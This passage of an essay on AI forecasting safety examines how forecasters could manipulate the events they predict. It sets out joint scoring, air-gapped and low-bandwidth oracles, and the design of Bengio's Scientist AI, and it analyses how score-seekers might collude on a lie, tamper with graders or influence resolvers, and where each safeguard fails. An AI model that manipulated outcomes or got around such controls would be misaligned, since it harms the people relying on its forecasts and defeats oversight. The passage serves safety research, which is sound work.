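Suppose two forecasters both claim that the risk with extra care is 95%, when it is really 20%. The hospital withholds care, and both score zero because they are equally accurate about the result. If one of them reported 20% instead, the hospital would provide the care. The honest forecaster's expected loss would be 0.16 and the other's would be 0.7225, so the honest one's expected score would be the difference, 0.5625. Each forecaster therefore has an incentive to abandon the joint lie. If both are honest, neither gains from steering the hospital towards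 a more predictable result, because that would improve both forecasts equally.

Hudson proves that this works for two or more forecasters. If everyone reports honestly, no forecaster can raise its expected score by changing its own report, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. The forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about the action taken, but being wrong about the other actions doesn't lower their scores. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only relative scores of this kind can guarantee honesty, and concludes that such an incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

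### When the forecasters disagree

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. This matters because a relative score removes a forecaster's stake in an event only when the forecaster agrees with its rivals. With the Brier score, a forecaster that reports r against a rival's report of s has a stake of 2(r − s) in the event happening. If both report 0.9, the stake is zero, compared with 0.80 under the ordinary Brier score. But a forecaster that reports 0.5 against a rival's 0.9 has a stake of 0.80 in the event *not* happening, while it would have no stake under the ordinary score.

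Forecasters in a real competition often disagree because they have read different things. Hudson's design may still work reasonably well if they can affect events only through the decision-maker's choice between listed actions. But if they can also act in the world or influence how someone resolves the question, disagreement gives them a reason to do so.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded influence by including each prediction's effect on the decision-maker's choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving earlier. With relative scoring, both measures of accuracy improved and the decision-maker did better.

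In one version, two slightly different predictions from the same network competed, so the benefit didn't depend on perfect agreement. That version also did best at correcting networks that had already learned to manipulate. It reduced manipulation faster and further than simply removing the reward for influence did. Hudson compares removing that reward to training only on historical data, so the result is some evidence that training on resolved questions may be a slow way to remove a manipulative habit. But these networks had learned the habit from a reward that directly encouraged influence, and they were far simpler than a language model.

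### A forecaster that wants absolute accuracy

According to Hudson, one way manipulative forecasting might arise is that a model trained on historical data generalizes to situations it can influence. Relative scoring would not necessarily help in that case, because the model might have learned to aim for accuracy regardless of its rivals' scores.

In the hospital example, two forecasters that each want the lowest possible loss can both claim that extra care is useless. Each then expects a loss of 0.09, and either would raise its own loss to 0.16 by telling the truth, so the lie is stable, although it was unstable under relative scoring. A single rival that wants the relative score would be enough to expose the lie. This is a reason to use forecasters with different training, since two copies of one model would probably share the same goal.

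Training on resolved questions with a relative score wouldn't teach a model to pursue that score. In GRPO, all the forecasts a model samples for a question can be scored against the same rival forecast and outcome. The relative score then subtracts the same amount from every reward, which cancels out when GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. The updates are identical to those from an ordinary Brier reward, so they can't favour a goal of beating the rival over a goal of being accurate. Using a different rival forecast for each sample would only add noise.

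### Cutting the forecaster off from the network

Developers can also leave the score unchanged and limit what the model can do. The developer who trained DeepSeek V3.1 suggests keeping the forecaster read-only and disconnected from outside networks until it gives its final output. If the isolation holds, the model can't email a minister, trade on a market, edit a web page that the resolver will read or tamper with a remote grader, whatever score it seeks.

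A forecaster that does live research is hard to isolate completely, because a search query is a message to another computer and fetching a web page can reveal information to whoever runs the site. A strictly air-gapped forecaster would need a copy of recent web pages that someone else had collected. The tools that imitate the internet in training could provide this, but the same developer found that the model forecast better with live tools, so a developer who wanted the extra accuracy would have to give up the air gap.

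The final forecast must also reach people to help them decide what to do. If a forecast of 95% would cause a run on a bank, isolating the computer that produced it wouldn't protect the bank. Removing the explanation would make persuasion harder and help against a model that writes whatever impresses its reader, but the number alone could still start the run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke studied this kind of restriction in a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its developers consider safe. A forecast in whole percentages has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits, which leaves little room for a hidden message or a clever argument. But Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

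They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. A question about a foreign election usually meets this test, but one about whether the reader will resign may not. They also require the model to care only about the reward for its current answer, because a series of individually harmless answers could be harmful together. A forecaster that wants a good record over a season would fail this condition, even if each answer were only a number.

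### Preventing the goal from forming

The designs described so far accept that the forecaster may be a score-seeker. Scientist AI aims to produce a predictor that doesn't have the goal of scoring well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents, and LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, has since developed the idea. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the means a system has to act. An air gap limits only the affordances, while Scientist AI would also limit goal-directedness and keep the intelligence.

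*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the most detailed technical version of this design. It first separates facts from claims in the training data. A confirmed measurement counts as a fact, while a newspaper's statement is recorded as something the newspaper said. The predictor then has to estimate whether the statement is true, so learning what people say is different from learning to repeat it. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from broad starting assumptions and a fixed dataset.

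Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Training on resolved questions largely meets this condition, but choosing the next generation of forecasters by their live records would violate it. The forecasting projects also start from language models that have already learned to imitate people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead specifies a predictor trained from scratch, and suggests applying the method to an existing language model only as an experiment.

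When a forecast could affect its own outcome, the predictor answers hypothetical questions about what would happen if people saw a given number. Separate code, with explicit rules that people can inspect, then selects which number to publish. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 50% and 95% would both be accurate once announced, and a score-seeker would publish 95%. The separate code could select 50% because it does less harm, or publish nothing if the predictor estimated that any forecast would raise the risk of serious harm too much.

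That protection relies on honest answers to the hypothetical questions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the approach would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI, and questions whether an AI that can't model itself could still predict the world. The later design at least doesn't require the predictor to be ignorant of itself, because the predictor must predict the effects of its own published answers.

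### What the safety theorem assumes

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a chosen limit even with the protective code in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialized predictors with similar training losses. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any such group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

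Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that neither can be computed directly in practice, and that the theorem follows by simple algebra once the limit on C is assumed. It reports no working implementation. It argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones. In one illustration, there are 10,000 safety decisions, and 1% of predictors make an error in the dangerous direction on each. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

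The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and a learned goal could make them occur together. In CoinRun, training produced a wrong goal that the reward never favoured, so the product of C and R can't have been tiny for that failure. Scientist AI partly addresses this, because its training must include safety-relevant questions, such as how publishing a forecast would change the risk of harm, whereas the CoinRun agent never saw a displaced coin in training.

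The formal version of consequence-invariance has a further gap concerning score-seeking. It requires training to treat a predictor the same as its mirror image, which swaps futures that were equally likely at the start. For example, suppose each step of a random walk goes up or down, and if the predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that a step will go up, that becomes the true probability. Training then can't favor a predictor for pushing the walk upwards.

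But a score-seeker needn't prefer either direction. It could publish 75% or 25% and expect a loss of 0.1875 either way, compared with 0.25 for publishing 50%. Each score-seeker that pushes up has a counterpart that pushes down, and treating the two alike doesn't make either unlikely. The training loss counts against both if they answer the hypothetical questions dishonestly, and so does the rule that live results must never influence training. The theorem also covers only harms that require large or coordinated errors, so it wouldn't cover a small exaggeration that changes one reader's decision.

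### Scores that the model may not be seeking

The counterfactual oracle and joint scoring both change what a model should do to get the best official score. They can restrain a model only if it has the goal of getting that score, and training on resolved questions doesn't particularly encourage that goal. Hiding the answer, as the counterfactual oracle does, has no effect when the outcome is already settled, and in joint scoring a rival's fixed forecast cancels out under GRPO. A model trained entirely under either rule could therefore still learn the goal of being found right.

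The rules are more promising for a model whose goal is to do whatever its current grader rewards. The late o3 checkpoint became much more honest when it believed graders reward honesty, so a similar forecaster might respond to a credible explanation of a new scoring rule. Its developers would have to keep that explanation true and make sure the model believed it.

Researchers could test whether a model follows the official score by using simulated readers whose decisions depend on the forecast. They would tell the model in some trials that the grader scores every answer, and in others that the grader scores only answers nobody reads. If publishing 0.9 would raise the chance of an event from 60% to 90%, a model that follows the official score should report 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A model that reports the same number in both may be a plain forecaster, which doesn't need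 the rule of scoring only unread answers, or it may have learned the goal of being found right, in which case the rule won't restrain it.
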